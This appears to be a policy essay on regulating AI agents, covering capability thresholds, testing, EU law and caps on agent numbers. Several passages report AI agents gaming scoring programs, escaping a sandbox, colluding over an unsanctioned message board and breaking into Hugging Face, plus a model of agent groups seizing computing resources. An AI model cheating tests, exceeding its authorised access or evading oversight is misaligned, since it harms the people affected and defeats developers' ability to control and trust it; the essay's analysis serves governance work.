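Zheng and colleagues applied the scales to two agents in use at the company. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can work at level 4, but the company permits only level 3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other systems that depend on the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It can work at level 3, but the company only lets it advise, which is level 2, because decisions about equipment are hard to reverse once the equipment is down a well, and a wrong one could endanger workers.

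These cases show that a company can use the scheme, but they provide no evidence that it reduces accidents. Zheng and colleagues did not compare the agents with similar ones under other rules, and they left measuring how much reviewers' judgements vary to future work. An outside regulator would need to check that variation before attaching penalties to the levels.

Permission levels also work only when operators respect them. A hospital can forbid its agent to send a prescription without a doctor's approval, but a criminal running the same model will grant it every available permission. Permission levels are therefore suited to preventing accidents by legitimate users, while preventing misuse requires limiting how capable the model is or who can obtain it.

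Boddy and Joseph want to place the limit inside the model. They define agency by three properties: how rigidly an agent keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a simple formula called a probe might estimate each property from those numbers. The operator could then adjust a property by shifting them:

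h ← h + αv

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the direction associated with the property, and α is the size of the shift. An α of 1 would move the probe's reading by one standard deviation. An agent that controls a water supply might get low settings for rigidity and independence but a high setting for persistence, so that it works reliably and still defers to people.

Boddy and Joseph suggest that regulators could then require tests before release, set limits for each industry and impose a ceiling on agency. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings. These measures all depend on the probes, which the paper proposes but does not test on agents. Earlier researchers used the method to read and change a chatbot's assumptions about its user, such as age and education. An agent's persistence over a week of work may be much harder to isolate. Someone who runs an open-weight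 model could also remove the adjustment.

### Where to put the line

A threshold should start from the harm it is meant to prevent. OpenAI places a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. These conditions are more informative than a score because they describe what an attacker would gain. But OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", so two careful evaluators could disagree. A regulator could remove some of the doubt by naming ten systems and setting the threshold at working exploits against five of them.

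A capability threshold can be fixed, or it can move as the best models improve. The EU AI Act uses a moving threshold: it defines the capabilities that create systemic risk as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This keeps the number of regulated models small, but a dangerous ability may fall below the threshold once it becomes common. A fixed threshold continues to cover that ability, but applies to more models over time. Fixed thresholds are better for preventing harm, because an agent that can break into a hospital's computer systems is no safer when a hundred others can do it too. If the aim is to limit unfair advantage, a moving threshold is better, because advantage depends on what everyone else has.

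A rule-maker can use time horizons to estimate how long a fixed threshold will last. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take to complete them. It then gives agents the same tasks and fits a curve to show how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% success rate. An agent with a horizon of 16 hours fails about half the tasks that take a person two working days, though it may finish the rest in minutes.

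Suppose a government sets a threshold at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, when the best agent has a horizon of 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every T months, the number of months before an agent crosses the line is

t = T × log2(threshold / present level).

The threshold is ten times agents' present time horizon, so they would reach it after about 3.32 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, as several measurements in 2026 suggest, that would take about 13 months. If it doubles every seven months, as it did in METR's figures for 2019 to 2025, it would take about 23 months. If legislators take two years to pass the law, agents could cross its threshold before then.

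Raising the threshold adds little time before agents reach it. Going from 160 to 320 hours adds only one doubling, or four to seven months. If the doubling time is four months, the government would have to set the threshold at 64 times the present level, or 1,024 hours, for it to last two years. Agents might become dangerous well before they reach that level.

The formula also shows when to start preparing. If developers need six months to build the safeguards required at the 160-hour line, and the horizon doubles every four months, they should start when the horizon reaches 160 / 2^(6/4), or about 57 hours. A rule could set a warning line there, requiring a safety plan but not yet restricting the agent.

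Nobody could enforce either threshold yet. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not tell whether an agent had reached 57 hours, let alone 160. The government would first have to pay for longer tasks. Having three people complete each of 50 tasks, at 160 hours per attempt, would take 24,000 hours of skilled work, or about 12 working years.

### How to test

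A test's result depends on decisions that a short legal definition can easily overlook, such as how to score cheating. An agent might, for example, exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR estimated 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR scored such attempts. METR does not consider these figures robust. The table shows what each would mean for the 160-hour threshold.

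| Estimated horizon | Time to 160 hours if it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 15 months | 27 months |
| 71 hours | 5 months | 8 months |
| Over 270 hours | Already crossed | Already crossed |

How evaluators score cheating can determine whether an agent reaches a 50% success rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 35 and cheats in 25. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 53% if they discard the 25 attempts, and 65% if they count them as successes.

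How to score cheating on a capability test depends on the purpose of the rule. An employer who wants working software should count it as failure. A regulator worried about hacking should give it some weight, because an agent that defeats the scoring program has shown some of the ability the rule covers. The rule should specify the scoring method before anyone runs the test, because afterwards the developer will know which method keeps its model below the threshold.

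OpenAI's tests of Astra raised further difficulties. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public between June and August. Astra succeeded on these much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

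A test with 20 items gives only a rough success rate. If an agent succeeded on ten, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. OpenAI also relied on tests led by experts. In these, Astra combined previously unknown flaws to take over a well-protected browser and run commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. These demonstrations are strong evidence that Astra has the ability, though they covered only one browser and one operating system.

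Safeguards can also hide an ability. OpenAI measured Astra's ability to write exploits under the reduced restrictions of its Daybreak programme, because a refusal shows little about whether the model could have done the task. Evaluators should test ability with as few safeguards as they safely can, then restore the safeguards and test how much danger remains.

Regulators should also test the complete agent. In ExxonMobil's drilling-data system, each component could work only at level 3, but together they reached level 4, so a regulator who tested the components separately would have assigned too low a level.

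### What follows when a model crosses the line

The consequence of crossing a capability threshold can range from a report to a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes principles for American legislation. Gupta summarises his ideas in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Under his proposals, companies could not train or deploy increasingly capable systems unless they met matching safety standards, and third-party auditors could block unsafe systems. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a more capable successor.

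Other politicians and experts consider this too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as AI "too powerful for humans to control". Defining the threshold matters far more for a ban than for a reporting duty, because a company that crosses it by mistake can comply only by stopping. Amodei replies that a ban is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

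OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra before it was sure that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model, including during training. The formal designation came on 1 September, so waiting for it would have left Astra running without these controls for another 25 days. A rule-maker could likewise require precautions when a developer cannot rule out that a model is above the threshold.

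The designation led OpenAI to set stricter conditions for Astra's release rather than refuse to release it. OpenAI initially limited the model's most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with plans to widen access through Daybreak. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can halt an agent's unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the broad release on 3 September, two days after the designation.

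It is harder to say which changes the threshold caused. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards to secure its systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for concern. Without the break-in, the same threshold might have led to a much milder response.

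Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the safeguards could also wrongly slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards made the risk low enough for release, but its figures leave room for disagreement. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's own refusals at least once. The chance of getting past the whole system could be lower, because separate filters might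 still stop the attack. But the calculation shows why a high refusal rate alone should not settle whether to release a model.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 revision commits the company to little, because its sections on safeguards do not state how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A legal threshold could require, for example, that outside testers spend 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a working exploit. The number of hours would be partly arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether the developer had met the requirement.

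A model can also be unfit for release for reasons a capability threshold does not cover. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI had authorised in internal tests. OpenAI held it back over this behaviour, although its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level and still went on sale. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. A government should likewise test whether an agent obeys its limits as well as how capable it is.

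### When to review the threshold

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. Most of the document dated from 2023. The company therefore had to revise its highest threshold just as it became relevant, when a strict rule would have constrained the company most. A scheduled review a year earlier would have put less pressure on the people deciding.

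The meaning of a level can also change between versions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes a first version with four levels, from Low to Critical, and interprets Critical as the point where training should stop. The 2025 version kept only High and Critical, and OpenAI released a Critical model under it. Stronger safeguards may justify the change, but anyone who remembered the old scale could misread the new one. A regulator that changes the consequences of a level should publish the old and new ones side by side.

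The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. This is sensible because refusing a request achieves less when another company's model will fulfil it. But every developer could use a competitor's weak safeguards to justify weakening its own. A public authority should therefore decide whether the clause applies, and any exemption should end when the competitor adds safeguards or withdraws its model.

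Compute thresholds need reviews for a different reason. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model trained with 10^25 operations could do what once required 8 × 10^25. If the threshold stayed the same, developers could reach the level of capability originally considered dangerous without crossing it.

That problem can only grow between reviews, so a rule should set a review date and list events that would bring it forward. The 160-hour threshold is expected to last 13 to 23 months, so a review after six months would leave time to act. A serious incident should trigger an earlier review. So should the best agents scoring nearly 100% on a test, because the test can then no longer distinguish between them.

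### Whether European law fits agents

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act covers agents in principle but is poorly suited to them in practice. Many of its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which the law identifies largely by intended use, such as deciding school admissions. This is difficult to apply to a general agent, which may both book holidays and screen job applicants. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 partly address this problem. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider has clearly excluded high-risk uses, and a disclaimer alone is not enough if such uses remain feasible and foreseeable.

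The Act's duties also fit agents awkwardly. High-risk systems must be accurate, but there may be no correct answer when an agent allocates housing aid and has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention. The Act requires a way to stop the system, but stopping an agent does not recover money it has already sent. The list of attacks that providers must guard against omits prompt injection. The provisions on unequal access to agents are mostly non-binding, so the Act does much more to address harm than unfair advantage.

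The Commission disagrees that it needs new safeguards. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes a spokesperson who said the EU had "everything in place". Developers of the most advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. Since August, the EU's AI Office has also been able to seek a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall. The voluntary Code of Practice requires signatories to test models with tools and as agents. They must assess risks including loss of control and cyber-attacks, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

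This is a good answer for the companies that build the largest models, but it barely covers the duties of companies that turn those models into agents. Even for the largest developers, formal powers may not be enough. Legal experts told Soares that it is unclear how the AI Office can act when a model still in testing damages a real system. OpenAI also failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

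The criticism therefore supports better standards and enforcement more than a separate law for agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati themselves ask for technical standards on oversight, data and performance, and for guidance on risks that arise when agents interact. The EU has delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. This gives it time to write those standards before companies must comply, although agents are already widely used.

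### Capable agents from small developers

Rules that depend on compute or revenue can miss a small company with a capable agent. A firm with $20 million in revenue can take a large developer's model, add tools and permissions, and sell an agent that makes payments or attacks networks. The firm has not trained a model using more than 10^25 operations, and its revenue is far below the $500 million threshold. It could also start from an open-weight model, which may be only months behind the best closed models. A threshold applied to each agent separately also misses a user who runs many weaker agents.

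Supporters of size thresholds can reply that the large developer remains responsible for its model. If Astra refuses to write an exploit, it should also refuse when a small company builds an agent on it, so one set of safeguards protects thousands of products. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that some risks are best handled at the model level, but add that the model's developer cannot foresee every combination of tools and settings. The reply is also weaker for open-weight models, because the small company can remove their safeguards.

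Cost is the better argument for exempting small firms. If a full programme of testing and reporting costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million line but 10% for a company with $20 million. Applying every duty to every firm could leave the market to a few large developers, which would make unequal access worse. Revenue can be a poor measure of what a company can afford, since a young company may have billions from investors and almost no sales, so a rule could also count spending on computing power.

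European law already offers a partial remedy, because its high-risk category depends on use. The category can cover a small provider of hiring agents or a company that adapts a general agent for hiring. In the second case, the original provider generally has to supply documentation and access for tests. A government could extend this approach to dangerous abilities by giving small developers a short, free test at a public institute before they sell an agent that can make payments, control equipment or attack networks. Only developers whose agents came close to the threshold would need the $2 million programme, and the institute could pay part of its cost.

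## Limiting how many agents act

Deployment caps, which limit the number of agents or how much they do, can constrain a user who gets around a capability threshold by running a thousand weaker agents. The caps are hard to enforce because agents are difficult to count and one person can pretend to be many.

### What counts as one agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household that asks Claude to improve its internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and works with some small open-weight agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents has used a defence contractor's network without permission. The 18 Claudes could count as one agent, since they began as identical copies, or as 18, since each had its own task and memory.

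Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from thick identity, which sorts the agents themselves into units with stable goals. They illustrate the need for thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If courts always blame Anna for what Betty does, Betty has no reason to stop. If the twins only care that one of them succeeds, punishing Anna alone won't deter them either. Most caps need only thin identity, because they apply to a person no matter how the software divides the work.

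Arbel and colleagues propose establishing both kinds of identity through the "A-corp", a company that AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. The law would recognise an agent's contract or payment only if it carried the company's digital certificate, so each one would be traceable to an owner. A cap could then cover everything done under one certificate, but it would also have to cover the combined activity of all the A-corps that one person owns.

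*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) defines a unit for a different purpose, to study whether a group of agents can grow by itself. A unit is an active AI system with its own model, tools, memory and computing budget. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. Copying a model's parameters or restarting a system adds to the count only if it produces another active system that can help the group grow. By this definition, the 18 Claudes might be a single unit.

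A rule-maker can avoid some of this difficulty by counting something other than agents. Suppose a user runs 1,000 copies of an agent from one account, and each copy takes 160 actions and processes a million tokens a day. The table compares this user with three others.

| User | Accounts | Running copies | Actions a day | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account with 1,000 copies | 1 | 1,000 | 160,000 | 1 billion |
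| The same copies spread over 1,000 accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 160,000 | 1 billion |
| One fast agent that does all the work | 1 | 1 | 160,000 | 1 billion |
| 1,000 copies that each check one price a day | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 million |

A limit of ten accounts would catch only the second user, though the first and third take just as many actions. A limit of ten copies would miss the third user and catch the fourth, who causes no trouble. Counting actions would treat the three heavy users alike, but it would count opening a page the same as filing a lawsuit, so a platform should count only the kinds of actions that cause trouble.

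Computing power is harder to hide by merging or splitting agents. Running a model takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens operations, so generating a billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^20 operations with a 100-billion-parameter model and a tenth of that with a 10-billion-parameter model. A user with a fixed amount of computing power can therefore get ten times as much text from the smaller model. The company that supplies the computing power can measure how much is used, but a platform usually sees only accounts and actions.

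### The Hugging Face incident

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports under the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents worked out how to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent several days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheating.

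*Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), gives further figures from the investigation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, about 58 each, and about 700 agents (58%) later took part in the attack.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale without anyone asking them to. It is weaker evidence that the number of agents was decisive, because there was no smaller group for comparison. A cap on customers would not have applied, since all the agents belonged to the developer. A more relevant rule would limit how many agents a developer may test at once before it has checked that the barriers between them hold.

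California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the suit covers the July incident and alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The court may have to consider what precautions a developer owes the public when it tests a large group of agents, although the allegations do not concern the number of agents as such.

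### A model of runaway growth

Crawley and Tanaka describe how a large number of agents could be dangerous even if no single agent is. Agents with goals that nobody intended might take over computing resources and use them to start or recruit more agents. The group would grow only if it gained agents faster than it lost them as budgets ran out or defenders shut agents down.

Suppose the group has N agents, which make a joint attempt to gain resources. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds κ new agents for each existing one. Meanwhile the group loses a fraction μ of its members. The expected change in its size is

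N × (κ × p(N) − μ).

If each agent works alone, its chance of success does not depend on how many others there are, so groups of ten and 10,000 either both grow or both shrink. If agents collaborate, a larger group may be more likely to succeed, so a small group can die out while a large group of the same agents grows. Ecologists observe a similar pattern, called the strong Allee effect, in animals that survive better together.

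To find the size at which decline turns into growth, Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through many possible sequences of steps. More agents can search further, but with diminishing returns:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ agents, and β, the collaboration gain, measures how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. Gains and losses balance when p(N) equals μ/κ, which gives a critical size of

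N₀ × [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the group needs a 20% success rate to maintain its size, and β is 0.035, which makes the critical size about 463 agents. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, a group of 16 shrinks by 5% per attempt on average while a group of 1,000 grows by about 1%, so a laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see no sign of the danger.

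The critical size is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β from OpenAI's published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a test of writing exploits, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other numbers unchanged, these give critical sizes of about 1,780 and 88. The way the agents work together also matters:

| Assumption about collaboration | Result in the example |
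|---|---|
| Useful work rises in proportion to numbers | Growth above 463 agents |
| Useful work rises more slowly than numbers | Growth above 1,714 agents |
| Useful work levels off because of a bottleneck | Growth above 550 agents |
| Crowding eventually reduces useful work | Growth only between 761 and 2,610 agents |

The model also assumes that the mix of agents stays the same, that resources never run short and that an agent's chance of being lost doesn't depend on the size of its group. The last assumption may be too pessimistic, because defenders should notice a large group more easily. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and do not claim that today's groups are near a threshold, so lawmakers should not write the figure of 463 into a law.

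They recommend "population pacing", in which a developer gradually enlarges a group of agents in a controlled environment and measures how the group's abilities change. The developer would repeat the measurements for each new generation of models, since fewer agents are needed to reach the threshold when each is more capable. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, more than 600 times as many as the 16 in the largest group for which it has published results on security-related tasks. A developer could start closing this gap by testing groups of 64, 256 and 1,024 agents.

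### Swarms in politics

Large numbers of agents can also mislead people about what others think. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) describes groups of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common aim while varying their wording, and adapt to people's reactions. Such a swarm can work across several platforms with little human oversight, and one operator could control thousands of fake personas.

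Schroeder and colleagues worry most about what they call synthetic consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, which is reasonable only if those others formed their views independently. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a proposal online, with 400 for it and 600 against. If an operator adds 200 invented supporters, a fifth as many as the real participants, opinion looks evenly split. With 500, support appears to be 60%.

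Other possible harms include spontaneous-looking harassment and floods of text meant to enter the training data of future AI models. Swarms could also make people distrust real accounts, including those wrongly accused of being bots.

The evidence for large political effects is still limited. Schroeder and colleagues present most of these harms as conditional, and they cite a 2016 Russian operation on Twitter that had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. One percent of users saw 70% of the operation's content. AI agents could remove some of the costs and delays that limited human operators, but producing more content would not necessarily give them more influence.

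A cap on how many copies of an agent run at once would not stop synthetic consensus, because one agent can write for 1,000 invented people in turn. The cap has to apply to identities. Schroeder and colleagues instead emphasise continuous monitoring for suspicious coordination, with public audits. They acknowledge that real grassroots campaigns also come in bursts and that operators could train swarms to imitate them. Monitoring can therefore flag accounts for a closer look, but a flag is poor grounds for automatically deleting their posts.

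### Six ways to limit numbers

| Instrument | What it limits | Who can enforce it | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per person or organisation | Agents run by one user | Developers and computing providers | Using several providers |
| Cap at the point of use | Comments, applications or purchases per person | Platforms and public offices | Extra identities |
| Rate limit | Actions per minute or day | Platforms | Extra accounts, or patience |
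| Fee or deposit | Actions that are worth less than they cost | Platforms and public offices | Money |
| Computing budget | Processing by an agent or group | Computing providers | Smaller models or other hardware |
| Aggregate ceiling | All agents in a group or place | Developers, platforms and governments | Hiding links between agents |

A general cap per person is the hardest to check because no provider sees everything a user runs. If five providers each limit a user to 20 agents, the user can still run 100, plus any open-weight agents on their own hardware. A cap at the point of use avoids this problem. For example, a ministry that accepts one comment per person doesn't need to know how many agents helped write it.

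A limit on how many agents run at once can still allow a lot of output. Ten agents that each finish a task in five minutes can complete 2,880 tasks a day. A rate limit restricts output directly. A common design gives each account a stock of permissions that refills at a steady rate. With a stock of 20 and one new permission a minute, an account can act 20 times immediately and at most 1,460 times in the first day. This protects a server from surges while letting ordinary users work in bursts, but a person with 100 accounts can take 146,000 actions in that first day.

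Fees and deposits make mass use expensive without requiring anyone to count agents. Suppose a public office takes a $10 deposit with each comment and keeps it if the office finds that the comment was filed under a false name. If the office catches 20% of false comments, someone who sends 10,000 of them must put down $100,000 and loses about $20,000. A company with $5 million at stake would hardly notice that loss, though the $10 deposit may deter a poor person from commenting. Payment alone therefore reduces spam but still lets the best-funded users participate as much as they like.

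A computing budget can limit an agent even if it splits into copies. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people affected by an agent help set its budget. A chip would run the agent only with a signed licence stating how much computing it could use and when the licence expired. Verified people would contribute a special currency for or against the agent. The mechanism takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots on each side and squares each sum, so that many small contributions outweigh one large one.

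In their example, five supporters contribute 4 units each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters' total is (5 × 2)² = 100 and the objector's is 36, so the supporters win although they contributed only 20 units. If the objector split her 36 units equally among nine fake identities, her total would be (9 × 2)² = 324 and she would win. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents such fraud.

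Contributions could increase the agent's budget only up to a safety ceiling. Chandra and colleagues exclude from this kind of vote any agent that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. They leave open how to stop an agent from manipulating voters.

A limit on total use by agents protects a shared resource directly, but it can create a race to claim places. Suppose a visa office can process 10,000 applications a day and reserves 4,000 places for agents. One travel agency's agents could fill all 4,000 by a minute after midnight. The office also needs a limit per applicant, or a lottery among everyone who applies that day.

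### Caps on applications and books

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, already caps the number of grant applications per investigator, partly because of AI. NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had allowed investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since the application deadline of 25 September 2025, it has accepted at most six per investigator per calendar year. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but exempts conference grants and training grants. NIH also does not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas.

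NIH expected the cap to affect few people. Only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). The cap is simple to apply because NIH only has to count named investigators, not the agents that helped them. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains that an application counts only against its principal investigators, including those who share the role. Ten colleagues could therefore submit 60 applications a year between them if each application had only one principal investigator.

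Universities adapted quickly. UC Davis' *NIH Update* advises researchers who may reach the limit to consider carefully whom they list as an investigator. Teams may follow this advice to share work honestly, but it could also encourage them to put someone else's name on a project.

The cap's effect on research is unclear. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that 24% fewer researchers won NIH's main type of grant in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024, down from 7,720 to 5,885. Fiscal year 2025 ended five days after the cap began, so the cap cannot explain the fall. NIH leaders pointed to a policy of paying for several years of a grant at once, which left less money for new grants. To judge the cap, NIH would have to compare the number and quality of applications before and after it began, and account for the change in funding.

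In June 2026 NIH asked for comments on limiting how many research grants one investigator may hold at once (NIH's *Feedback Sought* (2026)). It hoped that spreading money among more people might increase productivity and innovation. Granted AI (2026), a vendor of grant-writing software, warns that teams could name nominal investigators or combine several projects into one larger grant. These are predictions from a company with an interest in the subject, but either response would comply with the limit while defeating its purpose. After the consultation, NIH had not chosen a number or a starting date.

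In September 2023, amid concern about AI-generated books, Amazon limited people to publishing three new titles a day on Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service. Publishers could ask for an exception. The cap protects Amazon's systems from sudden surges in uploads much better than it protects readers from poor books. It stops someone from uploading hundreds of books in an afternoon but still allows 1,095 a year, far more than any person could write.

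Caps like these restrain unusually heavy users but don't prevent a general rise in use. Suppose 50,000 people send an office 60,000 applications a year, and 99% of them send no more than four. A cap of four per person affects only 500 people. If agents then make applying so easy that everyone sends four, the office receives 200,000 applications without anyone exceeding the cap. The office would need a lower cap, more staff or a quicker way to reject weak applications.

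A cap should be based on how people behaved before agents, as NIH's figure allows. The office should also let people with good reasons exceed it. If all 500 of the heaviest users ask for an exception and each request takes half an hour to review, the office will spend 250 hours on reviews, which may be worthwhile to avoid blocking a legal aid charity.

### Tying the cap to a human

A limit on agents per person fails if one person can pass as a thousand people. Signed identification can show which developer's agent is visiting a website, but not whether 1,000 of that developer's agents belong to one customer. A personhood credential can fill this gap. An issuer checks that someone is a distinct human and gives her one credential, which she can use without revealing her name.

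A user's credential contains a secret number. When she visits a website, her software combines the secret with the site's address to produce a pseudonym, and proves that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential. Her pseudonym is the same each time she returns, so the site can add up everything her agents do there, but it is different on every other site, so sites cannot easily compare records.

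World, a company that verifies people by scanning their irises, has applied this idea to agents. Its AgentKit lets a person link agents to her World ID, so a website can detect that several agents act for the same person. The site could then offer each person 100 free requests a day, however many agents she uses.

Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, has worked on anonymous rate-limiting credentials, which limit a user's visits without giving her even a lasting pseudonym. Suppose a user receives a credential for 100 visits. On each visit, her software produces a new tag and proves that it is one of the 100 she may use. The website cannot link two tags to the same user, but a 101st visit would repeat an earlier tag and the site would refuse it. The credential does not itself prove that its holder is human. Someone who obtains 50 of them can make 5,000 visits, so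 the issuer still has to decide who gets one and how often.

**Bought and borrowed identities.** A personhood credential proves that a human obtained it, but not that the same person controls the agent using it. If people will rent out their credentials for $15 a month, a company can rent 1,000 for $15,000 a month. Each false comment then costs $15 if the limit is one comment per credential a month, but only 37.5 cents if the limit is 40. Strict caps at the point of use therefore make buying identities less worthwhile. Issuers can also require people to renew their credentials in person, but a determined seller could attend the appointment and then hand over the new credential. Someone with a credential from each of five issuers also gets five times the limit unless the issuers can detect duplicates.

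**Privacy.** Anonymous credentials keep a website from learning who its visitors are, but the issuer may hold identity documents or biometric data. Spain's data protection authority ordered World, then called Worldcoin, to stop collecting such data in March 2024. A rule-maker also has to choose between counting people and tracing them. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to find the human behind a harmful act, which a fully anonymous credential prevents. Tracing makes sense for payments, where a victim may need compensation. A consultation on government policy only needs to stop people from commenting more than once, and critics of the government have good reason to stay anonymous.

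**People without credentials.** If 4% of a country's five million adults lack the documents or device needed to get a credential, requiring one shuts out 200,000 people. A public service should let them prove their identity at an office or library and give them the same allowance as credential holders. It should also count each application towards the limit of the person who benefits, rather than the person who files it. Otherwise, a social worker who uses an agent to help 60 clients would reach a limit of six applications after the first few clients.

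### Legitimate mass use

Running many agents is often harmless and useful. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at once were trying to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluid flow. Arbel and colleagues note that one commercial model, Kimi K2.5, can direct up to 100 subagents on a single complex task. A national limit of ten agents per person would prohibit both uses, as well as the 17 copies that try to fix a household's internet connection.

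General caps are even harder to set for organisations. A company whose 5,000 employees each use five agents runs 25,000 agents, though no one person has an unusual number. A limit of five per employee would allow this, but it would give a three-person research company only 15. A fixed limit for every organisation would favour those that could split into several companies.

How much a cap hinders users depends on how much additional agents help. Crawley and Tanaka cite research in which success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. Under this pattern, every doubling adds about the same amount, so going from 512 agents to 1,024 helps no more than going from one to two. A high cap would hinder most users little, though the last doubling might still solve a problem that no smaller group could.

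Limiting how many agents each person can use can also widen the gap between users. Several cheap agents attempting the same task in parallel can sometimes match one expensive agent, so a limit of one agent each would favour people who can afford the best one. If the aim is fairness, a cap on the number of comments, applications or bids each person can submit treats users of cheap and expensive agents alike.

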